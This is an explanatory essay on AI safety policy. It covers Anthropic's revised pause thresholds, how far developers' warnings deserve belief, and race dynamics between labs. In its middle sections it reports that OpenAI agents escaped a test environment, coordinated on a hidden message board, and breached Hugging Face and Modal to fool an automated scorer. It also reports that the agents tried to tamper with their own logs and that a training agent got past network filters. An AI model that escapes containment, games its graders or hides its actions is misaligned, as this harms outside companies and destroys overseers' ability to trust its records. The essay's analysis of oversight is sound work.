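People disagree about how firm Anthropic's pause promise ever was. The original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures can't keep up. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote contained an exception for rivals, which made the whole commitment conditional in principle. Many readers thought the commitment was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

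Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite. Anthropic's main reason for it was that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also blamed ambiguous tests, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, and a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety. Williams and Freund say the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause or very costly safeguards.

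Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, the situation that most worries advocates of early action. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

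Critics saw the rewrite as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that some observers had concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Even so, Williams and Freund came to view the revision more favourably, because they prefer an honest account of a company's limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also value the new reports, in which Anthropic must assess the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally.

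They defend Anthropic's honesty persuasively, but concede that a voluntary threshold may not survive competition. Karnofsky's 2024 paper *If-Then Commitments* had already warned that voluntary promises probably won't stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and suggested escape clauses until regulation can bind everyone.

A company can revise a threshold because it has learned more about the risk, without retreating from its commitment. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards, because it had concluded that the abilities it first described didn't justify them. The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, by contrast, imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause if AI showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour, argues that models have since shown it or come close,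 and concludes that companies should pause now. But people in 2020 knew less about which behaviours were dangerous, so some of their thresholds would have been mistakes.

Outsiders can judge a revision partly by when it comes and who approves it. A change made years before any model is near the threshold is easier to trust than one made when a model is about to cross it. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July 2026, when its measurements were close to the limit. It may have had good reasons. It said it wanted to capture the start of runaway improvement, which it had found hard to define. But nobody outside the company's governance has to agree to such changes. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

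### Deciding that someone has crossed it

Anthropic considers the same threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. The second condition requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to research. For example, if computing power and efficiency each tripled in a normal year, the combined gain would be ninefold. At double the rate, two years of such progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain. The second condition also requires that automation plausibly caused much of the doubling and that the trend will likely lead to still greater acceleration.

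In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. But in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

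On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are consistent because the threshold covers expected acceleration. Acting on expectations makes sense because measurements of progress describe research that has already happened, but it makes the decision much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, and METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic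 said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.

Crossing the threshold required Anthropic to stop work only if one of its two promises about competitors applied. At this stage, it plans to log all critical development work and use AI to look for threats in the logs, invest in ambitious security research, and publish its findings for outside review. On 30 November it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), but that was a separate choice. Dario Amodei has proposed a legally required wait before a much stronger model helps build the next one, which would give this kind of threshold a fixed consequence.

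### Thresholds in law

A statute could provide the outside judge that a voluntary framework lacks, but legislators have to base the threshold on something officials can measure. Bommasani and colleagues compare the options by when each can be measured, how easily people can agree on the result, and whether outsiders can check it.

| Measure | When it is known | What it measures badly |
|---|---|---|
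| Training computation | Before training | Danger, because it ignores how people use the model, computation spent while the model runs, and models that learn cheaply from the output of larger ones |
| Developer's revenue or size | At any time | Danger from small companies with powerful models |
| Capability in tests | After training | Abilities that testers fail to bring out, and risks that nobody has thought to test |
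| Number of users | After release | Harm from a single attacker, and the use of models whose weights anyone can download |

Training computation is a popular threshold measure because a company can estimate it in advance and a data centre operator can check it. Bommasani and colleagues would use it only as an easy first filter for finding models that deserve closer study. They advise against relying on company size, because a small organisation, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, can produce an influential model. The revenue thresholds in California and New York can miss such developers too.

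Of the possible triggers for a rule, capability is the closest to what legislators care about, but it is measured too late for some rules. A government can't require precautions during training if it learns only afterwards that the model was covered. Companies may also test their own models leniently. New York City's law on automated hiring tools let employers judge whether it applied to them, and few reported that it did. One advantage of capability tests is that outsiders with access to the model can repeat them.

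California and New York require large developers to write safety frameworks, but let each company decide which capabilities are dangerous and how to test for them. In 2024 Karnofsky hoped governments might be able to write proven if-then commitments into regulation in about two years. Governments have made companies write frameworks in that time, but haven't set common thresholds.

### Whether thresholds settle the timing dispute

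If-then commitments let people with very different forecasts agree today on what a developer must do when a model can help someone make a weapon. Governments can also use thresholds to trigger smaller steps. Sarma and colleagues suggest that once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or substantially automates more than half of AI research, officials should revise any plan that assumes slow progress. These thresholds wouldn't need to be exact, because a false alarm would take up only a few meetings.

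Expensive safeguards bring back the disagreement over dates, because someone has to start building them before the threshold is crossed, and how much to spend now depends on when they expect to need them. The standard of proof also affects when a rule takes effect. Suppose evaluators put the chance that the best models can help a novice make a weapon at 10% in 2026, and raise it by 20 percentage points each year. A rule that applies at 10% takes effect in 2026, while a rule that names the same capability and relies on the same tests but applies at 90% takes effect in 2030. People who favour early action will want the first rule and people who would wait for a demonstrated danger will want the second, so they could agree on the wording of a threshold but differ by four years on when the rule should take effect.

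Some advocates of early action reject the approach altogether. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, a post on LessWrong, proposes an international treaty based on if-then commitments, and one commenter asks whether the plan is to "race to the brink" and hope to stop there. The objection is strongest for loss of control, since a model that could escape might also be able to hide that ability from its testers. It is weaker for biological weapons, where developers have already added safeguards while still unsure of the danger.

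With thresholds, the dispute over when to act therefore becomes mostly a dispute over how much evidence is required and who judges it. This is still useful, because evaluators can examine a particular model but not a forecast for 2045. Thresholds favour early action if an independent body applies a standard such as "cannot rule out", and delay if developers decide for themselves when the evidence is strong enough.

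## Developers' honesty as evidence about urgency

Governments learn much of what they know about frontier models from the companies that develop them. These developers run most of the tests, keep the records and often decide whether their own models have crossed a threshold. Anyone judging how urgent the danger is must therefore decide how far to believe developers and their staff.

In this argument, "honesty" can mean sincerity (the speaker believes the statement), accuracy (the statement matches the facts), or full disclosure (the speaker leaves out nothing important). An engineer can sincerely overestimate a model, and a company can publish an accurate press release that omits its worst incident of the year.

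### Three inferences

Many advocates of early action argue that governments should act because the people who know most about frontier AI are frightened of it, and say so even when it could hurt their careers or their employer's sales. Members of Congress reasoned this way in September 2026, after warnings from Anthropic staff. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes one House Democrat as saying, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency."

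Sceptics discount the same warnings as marketing, because a product that might end the world sounds like a very powerful product. Others suspect regulatory capture. In "The Politics of Superintelligence", a December 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*, James O'Sullivan argues more broadly that prophecies of superintelligence are a way of exercising power, since they make the people building AI seem indispensable and draw attention away from the harm it already does. This criticism doesn't depend on anyone lying, since sincere prophecies could have the same effect. It also doesn't show that the prophecies are false, because a warning can benefit the person who gives it and still be correct.

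The third argument is that AI companies conceal things, so outsiders need to look inside them whatever the companies believe. In 2024, 13 people signed a letter from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It argued that without effective government oversight of the companies, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Concealment alone is weak evidence of danger, since companies also hide trade secrets and embarrassing mistakes, so it supports inspections and reporting duties better than it supports a pause.

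### How much a warning should change an estimate

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new kind of AI is dangerous, and then its developer issues a warning. A candid firm would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it isn't, since even a careful firm sometimes raises a false alarm. After a candid firm's warning, the chance of danger is:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.34 ≈ 53%

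A self-promoting firm would warn with probability 0.9 either way, so its warning leaves the estimate at 20%. If the firm is equally likely to be either type, its warning raises the estimate to 29%.

| Type of firm | Chance of a warning if there is danger | Chance of a warning if there is none | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.9 | 0.2 | 53% | 3% |
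| Self-promoting | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% | 20% |
| Equally likely to be either | 0.9 | 0.55 | 29% | 5% |

If the marketing argument is right, a developer's warning provides no evidence, so the estimate only returns to 20%. A sceptic needs some other reason to go lower.

A warning is also evidence about the firm that issues it. Self-promoting firms warn more often, so the chance that this firm is candid falls from 50% to about 27% after a warning. Repeated warnings give outsiders less and less reason to believe the firm.

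If a developer's warning raises the estimate of danger, its silence must lower it, though not necessarily by as much. Someone who treats warnings as proof of danger and silence as proof of a cover-up would reach the same conclusion whatever the developer did, so the developer's behaviour can't be evidence for it. The same applies to a sceptic who dismisses every warning as hype and takes every reassurance as good news.

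Additional warnings count for less when they rest on the same information. Two candid and independent warnings would raise the estimate from 20% to about 84%. If the second speaker has only read the first one's memo, the estimate should stay at 53%, where the first warning put it. More than a thousand AI company employees signed the July petition for pacing, but many of them work in the same few buildings and see the same results. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, so OpenAI employees who signed it probably took less of a risk than one might assume of people signing a petition.

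### Costly signals

Outsiders can't see whether a firm is candid, but they can see what it loses by issuing warnings. A costly signal is an act that is informative because someone who didn't mean it would lose a lot by doing it. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973, using education as an example. Employers can infer that workers are able from their education, even if it taught them nothing useful, as long as less able workers find it harder to complete.

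A signal separates candid firms from self-promoters only if sending it is worthwhile for the candid firm but not for the self-promoter. Suppose a frightening announcement brings $50 million worth of free publicity. If the announcement costs nothing, both types of firm will make it. If the firm must also give up $200 million in sales, the self-promoter would lose $150 million and so has no reason to make it. The candid firm might still make it if it thinks the product could cause a catastrophe.

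In practice, such a sacrifice rarely separates candid firms cleanly from self-promoting ones. Suppose a candid firm would make it with probability 0.5 if there is danger and 0.05 if there is none, while a self-promoting firm would make it with probability 0.1 either way. If the firm is equally likely to be either type, seeing the sacrifice raises the estimate of danger from 20% to 50%, compared with 29% for a warning that involves no sacrifice. It also raises the chance that the firm is candid from 50% to about 58%.

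People who resign often give up their salaries and sometimes a career. Their resignations are most informative when they explain why they left. TheWrap counts two other departures in 2026 among the warning signs. Chloe Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left abruptly in July, but her departure is very weak evidence without a stated reason. Mrinank Sharma, who built Anthropic's safeguards research team, left in February and wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", not only from AI.

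Lost revenue is harder to measure. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from general release in April, which presumably cost it sales. But the announcement also publicized Mythos's ability to find security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades, and Axios describes it as jolting the Trump administration into a new role as gatekeeper. A firm short of chips may also lose little by withholding a model it couldn't have supplied to everyone. Outsiders would need to know what the firm would have earned in order to judge the sacrifice.

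Whether a disclosure goes against a developer's interest depends on its content. A developer's admission that it doesn't know how to control its model, or didn't notice what the model was doing, is much harder to explain as marketing than a claim that the model is dangerously capable, which could appear in an advertisement.

A sacrifice, however large, is evidence of sincerity but not of accuracy. People have given up careers, and sometimes their lives, for beliefs that turned out to be wrong. A sacrifice supports a forecast only if the person who made the sacrifice was in a position to know whether the forecast was accurate.

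### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. Coxon wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Newsday's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

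*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Coxon's argument that both companies' safety work is inadequate given the pressure they are under. Coxon didn't accuse either company of faking that work. Researchers see the hazards and carry on because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon also argued that private companies shouldn't make this decision alone.

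Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making an AI system's goals match what people intend), publicly agreed. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote, putting the chance above 10% within the next decade. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but added that the company still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and that it wasn't clear it was getting closer to one.

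Both statements look sincere. Coxon said the warning was not a "marketing stunt" and left the industry. That was a sacrifice, although Coxon benefited from the attention and outsiders don't know how much money Coxon gave up. Hubinger did not resign, but the admission that Anthropic had no plan was awkward for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. It was less awkward than it would have been for another developer, because Anthropic has long presented itself as the one that takes the danger seriously.

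Their accuracy is much harder to judge. Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, finds Coxon's interviews underwhelming. Coxon seems to have worked at Anthropic for only a few months and offered little hard evidence of what happened inside. Shultz also caught a minor factual error, Coxon's claim that nothing ever leaks from Anthropic, which shows that a sincere insider can be wrong even about their own company. Coxon was due to testify to New York City Council on 5 October alongside representatives of large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Council members could ask at such a hearing for the specifics that Shultz found lacking.

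Insiders' alarm may also partly reflect who takes these jobs. People already worried about AI are more likely to apply to a company known for safety, so some of the fear at Anthropic probably predates their work there. Coxon said that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well, while many at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized" them. If so, access to frontier models doesn't by itself make people afraid, and the frightened employees' opinions are weaker evidence than they would be if everyone with the same access agreed.

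Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, not a calculation that others could check. But even a tenth of it would be a 1% chance of human extinction within a decade, which would justify a good deal of preparation. To dismiss the figure as a reason to act, a sceptic would have to discount it far more heavily or argue that none of the available measures would help.

The estimate is less about present models than the headlines suggested. In the same post, Hubinger called the risk from them low but worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic thought was happening faster than expected. The statement therefore supports urgency only together with the earlier premises about arrival and lead time. Someone who doubts that recursive self-improvement will proceed quickly could accept that Hubinger is completely sincere and still see no need to hurry.

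### The July 2026 incident

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. The incident is a better test of OpenAI's accuracy and disclosure than of its sincerity, because the company didn't know what its agents were doing for most of the incident.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and had reached the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July didn't know about the board or understand its significance. Their repairs happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt it, and within days they were inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

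Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it found that its own agents were responsible.

| Date | What the public learned | Who disclosed it |
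|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face had suffered a breach | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI's agents had caused it | OpenAI |
| By 29 July | The agents had also compromised an account at Modal Labs, a cloud company, and breached other services | Modal's technology chief and OpenAI |
| 29 July | A detailed technical account of the breach | Hugging Face |
| 5 August | The agents had coordinated through a message board, and the activity leading up to the attack had begun in May | OpenAI staff at a security conference |
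| 26 August | OpenAI's full account, including the early signs it had missed | OpenAI |
| 26 August | An outside analysis of what the agents did and why | METR and Redwood Research |

OpenAI disclosed its role within about a day of discovering it. A reporting deadline like New York's 72 hours would have made no difference, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. The disclosure was less voluntary than it looks, because Hugging Face had already announced the breach and might have traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI's disclosure of the signs from May is better evidence of candour, because outsiders would have struggled to find them. The company conceded that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

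Neither OpenAI's nor Hugging Face's early public accounts named Modal, which OpenAI's agent had also breached (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI AI agent escape extended to Modal Labs, report reveals*). Modal's technology chief confirmed the breach to reporters (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*). At around the same time, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had reached other services (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services*). OpenAI was still investigating, so the omission could reflect either ignorance or concealment. In August, 51 House Democrats signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic, which had reported a similar escape, to explain themselves, and also called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*).

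OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They identified about 1,200 agents that had used the message board, about 700 of which later took part in the attack.

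The investigators also corrected most press accounts, which said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. They found that the agents had worked out, within hours of finding one another, how to produce the answers. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it into accepting answers they had got by cheating. They also tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions. Trying to hide cheating is more worrying than cheating alone, because it bears on whether people can trust a model's records of its own behaviour.

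OpenAI set limits on the investigation. It covered only 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose (Greenblatt, 2026), so it left out both the signs in May and the week in which OpenAI discovered what had happened. OpenAI could redact the report, although the investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Redwood Research adds that the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their account after feedback from OpenAI. They didn't see OpenAI's own report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their job. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report omits the instructions its researchers gave the agents. Without those instructions, readers can't judge how far the agents departed from them.

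OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It also disclosed that it had failed to notice the attack for a week, and it let outsiders describe the cover-up. A company that only wanted to advertise would have little reason to do either, though a sceptic could still call the story advertising too, because it shows how capable OpenAI's agents are. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, also calls the incident a major warning shot and thinks it may be the last.

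Of the three inferences, the incident best supports the call for outside oversight, though that oversight would need to do more than require companies to tell the truth. The main failure was that OpenAI didn't know what was happening, and a fully candid company would have had the same problem. METR proposed in July that companies systematically log such incidents and open the most serious ones to independent investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Logging might have helped here, because one team had already seen in May what the people responding in July needed to know.

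### The October dismissals

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the July incident, and Korbak was its technical contact with METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but didn't disclose the specific violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

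The three published a letter on 8 October. They denied leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to the press and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. Each also gave a separate explanation:

- Korbak reported being told, in conversation but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT department hadn't removed it when she asked.
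- Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter says Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

Both accounts could be true, since Korbak may have broken OpenAI's rule about what to share with METR even if sharing information with METR was the job. Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict access to executives' email and unreleased research, but they can also enforce such rules selectively. OpenAI has published too little for outsiders to tell whether it did. The case is weak evidence that OpenAI punishes people for raising safety concerns, and it provides almost no evidence about how dangerous its models are.

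The dismissals may matter more for their effect on what employees say in future. According to the letter, the dismissals and the way OpenAI communicated them have made current staff afraid to speak. Suppose that staff at a candid firm would once have warned with probability 0.9 if there was danger and 0.2 if there wasn't, and that fear cuts these probabilities to 0.3 and 0.05. If the estimate of danger starts at 20%, silence would once have lowered it to 3%, but now lowers it only to about 16%. A warning now raises it to 60% instead of 53%, because only people who are fairly sure will take the risk. But there will be far fewer warnings, so governments that rely on insiders to raise the alarm would be much less reassured by silence.

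The three researchers also feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting what outside auditors can see. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini.

### Checking developers from outside

Independent scores can measure how much developers disclose without requiring a judgment about their motives. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, rates companies out of 100 on what they publish about their models and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computation they used, and what happened after release.

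The scores fell partly because the 2025 edition added new questions and rated some secretive companies for the first time. They measure how much a company publishes, not whether the information is accurate or whether the company has noticed its own problems. They support the claim that governments can't rely on voluntary disclosure, but they don't show which companies are more truthful about danger.

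In September, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern is sincere but argues that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he isn't worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf adds that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they became inconvenient.

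The stock market listing is fair evidence of a developer's priorities but poor evidence of its beliefs. Coxon says frightened people keep building AI because they expect everyone else to be less responsible. Someone who believed that would want to raise money and win the race, but so would someone who cared only about profit, so the listing doesn't show which motive is at work. Karpf notices a related problem with Amodei's essay. Readers who already trust Amodei will see responsible leadership in it, and those who don't will see a huckster. In the numerical example, too, a warning's effect depends on what the reader already thinks of the firm.

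Karpf's practical objection is stronger. Amodei compares the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose fines. Evaluators without that backing, earning perhaps a fifth of what the staff around them earn, would be tempted to apply for jobs at the company they were checking. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

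METR and Redwood Research showed this year that evaluators can disagree with the companies that give them access. They published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, and METR publicly questioned Anthropic's risk report. But OpenAI and Anthropic both limited what the evaluators could examine or publish. Only a law could give evaluators access that a company cannot narrow or withdraw.

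## Developers' restraint and the need for rules

Developers' restraint may be better evidence of how dangerous they think AI is than their statements are. Restraint here means forgoing a profitable action because it might cause harm. A delay does not count if the company had no profitable alternative, for instance because a training run went badly or chips arrived late, or if a government imposed it. For example, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in mid-2026 to comply with export controls, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

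Outsiders often can't tell these cases apart. When OpenAI slowed some of its training in August, some observers wondered whether "paused for safety" would become the standard excuse for a disappointing training run (刘, 2026, *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, in Chinese). It can also be hard to tell how much a company has given up. In September Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), so it may have given up little by delaying.

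People draw opposite conclusions from developers' restraint, even from the same pause. Some argue that developers hold back when it matters, so legislation can wait. Others point out that developers themselves say they can't hold back for long while their rivals race, so legislation is needed now. Which side is right depends largely on what a company gains by racing while its rivals hold back.

### Why a company might not hold back alone

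Suppose two developers each choose between racing and holding back. Holding back might mean spending three more months on safety before training the next model. The table shows the payoffs for each outcome, with one developer's first and its rival's second.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Developer races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A company does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Game theorists call racing the dominant strategy. Both companies therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Better information doesn't solve it, because a company that was certain its rival was holding back would still race to get 4 instead of 3.

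A law could change the payoffs. With a penalty of 2 for racing, a lone racer gets 2 and two racers get 0 each. A developer that holds back gets 3 if its rival also holds back and 1 if its rival races, so holding back is better whatever the rival does. Any penalty above 1 would have this effect if the regulator caught every racer. If it caught only half, the penalty would have to exceed 2.

But racing alone may be worth less than 4. A hurried model might break into other companies' systems, for example, and leave its developer facing lawsuits. If racing alone pays only 2.5, a company that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too, while one that expects its rival to race will still race. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is the better choice when:

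3*p* + (1 − *p*) > 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

This is true when *p* is above two-thirds. Verification may then be enough, without a penalty, if inspectors can make each company sufficiently confident that the other will hold back. That confidence is harder to achieve with more companies. If each of five rivals is independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all five do is only 59%.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out the underlying argument. All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote it. The paper identifies five conditions that make it easier for companies to cooperate, and each corresponds to a number in the example.

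| Condition | Effect in the example |
|---|---|
| High trust between developers | Raises *p* |
| Large shared gains from cooperation | Raises the 3 |
| Small losses for a company that holds back alone | Raises the 1 |
| Small gains for a company that races alone | Lowers the 4 |
| Large shared losses if everyone races | Lowers the 2 |

In the assurance game, a developer must be at least two-thirds confident that others will hold back before it is worth doing the same. Raising the payoff for holding back alone from 1 to 1.5 would lower that threshold to a half.

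Askell and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. Being first may bring little advantage, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and from how customers and regulators respond to it. They assume companies are driven only by profit to examine a bad case, not because they believe it, and warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling.

Developers also face this choice repeatedly. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a company that races against a restrained rival gains 1 immediately, but loses 1 in every later round if the rival responds by racing from then on. Holding back is worthwhile if there is always at least a 50% chance of another round. A developer that expects recursive self-improvement to give it a lead that rivals can't close may expect no further rounds. Restraint over ordinary releases is therefore weak evidence that companies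 would hold back when it mattered most.

### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November. In *GPT-2: 1.5B Release*, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

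OpenAI gave up little money by delaying the full release of GPT-2, since it wasn't selling the model, and the announcement brought it a lot of publicity. The delay also had limited effect. By August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, and sceptics remember it as a false alarm, but OpenAI couldn't be sure of that in February and lost little by delaying release for nine months to find out. The episode is better evidence of how long one company can keep a capability to itself, in this case about six months. OpenAI offered the successor, GPT-3, only through its own service. This let it cut off abusive users but also charge for access, so the decision is weak evidence of restraint.

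In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It also offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits. This is stronger evidence of restraint than the delayed release of GPT-2, because Anthropic already had paying customers for its models and so had more to lose. The sacrifice is hard to measure, however, because Anthropic gained publicity and may have lacked the chips for a general release.

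The restriction didn't last long. By November Anthropic was selling one underlying model in two forms: Fable 5.2, which had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, and Mythos 5.2, which was for approved organisations. Rivals were also close behind. Nolan reports that by July US officials had found capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 similar to those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's models. A head start of a few months can still be valuable if defenders use it to repair software, but it is much less useful against a danger that takes years to prepare for.

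### OpenAI's two pauses

According to Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" that its forthcoming model Astra had critical cyber capabilities, and paused some of the work on it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave the July incident as a second reason for slowing down. The company paused again in September after an agent in training got past its network restrictions.

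| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two weeks; the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer | 20 September to 1 October |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning for the latest models intended for release | Training and evaluation of the most capable models |
| Cause | The July incident, and signs that Astra might cross OpenAI's critical cyber threshold | An agent exploited a gap in a network filter to reach a public chatbot |
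| What changed | New monitoring, designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity | Frontier training without live internet access, and a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order |

The August details come from Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* and from 刘, who adds that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. Altman still expected to release a new model soon, but said the pause would affect later ones.

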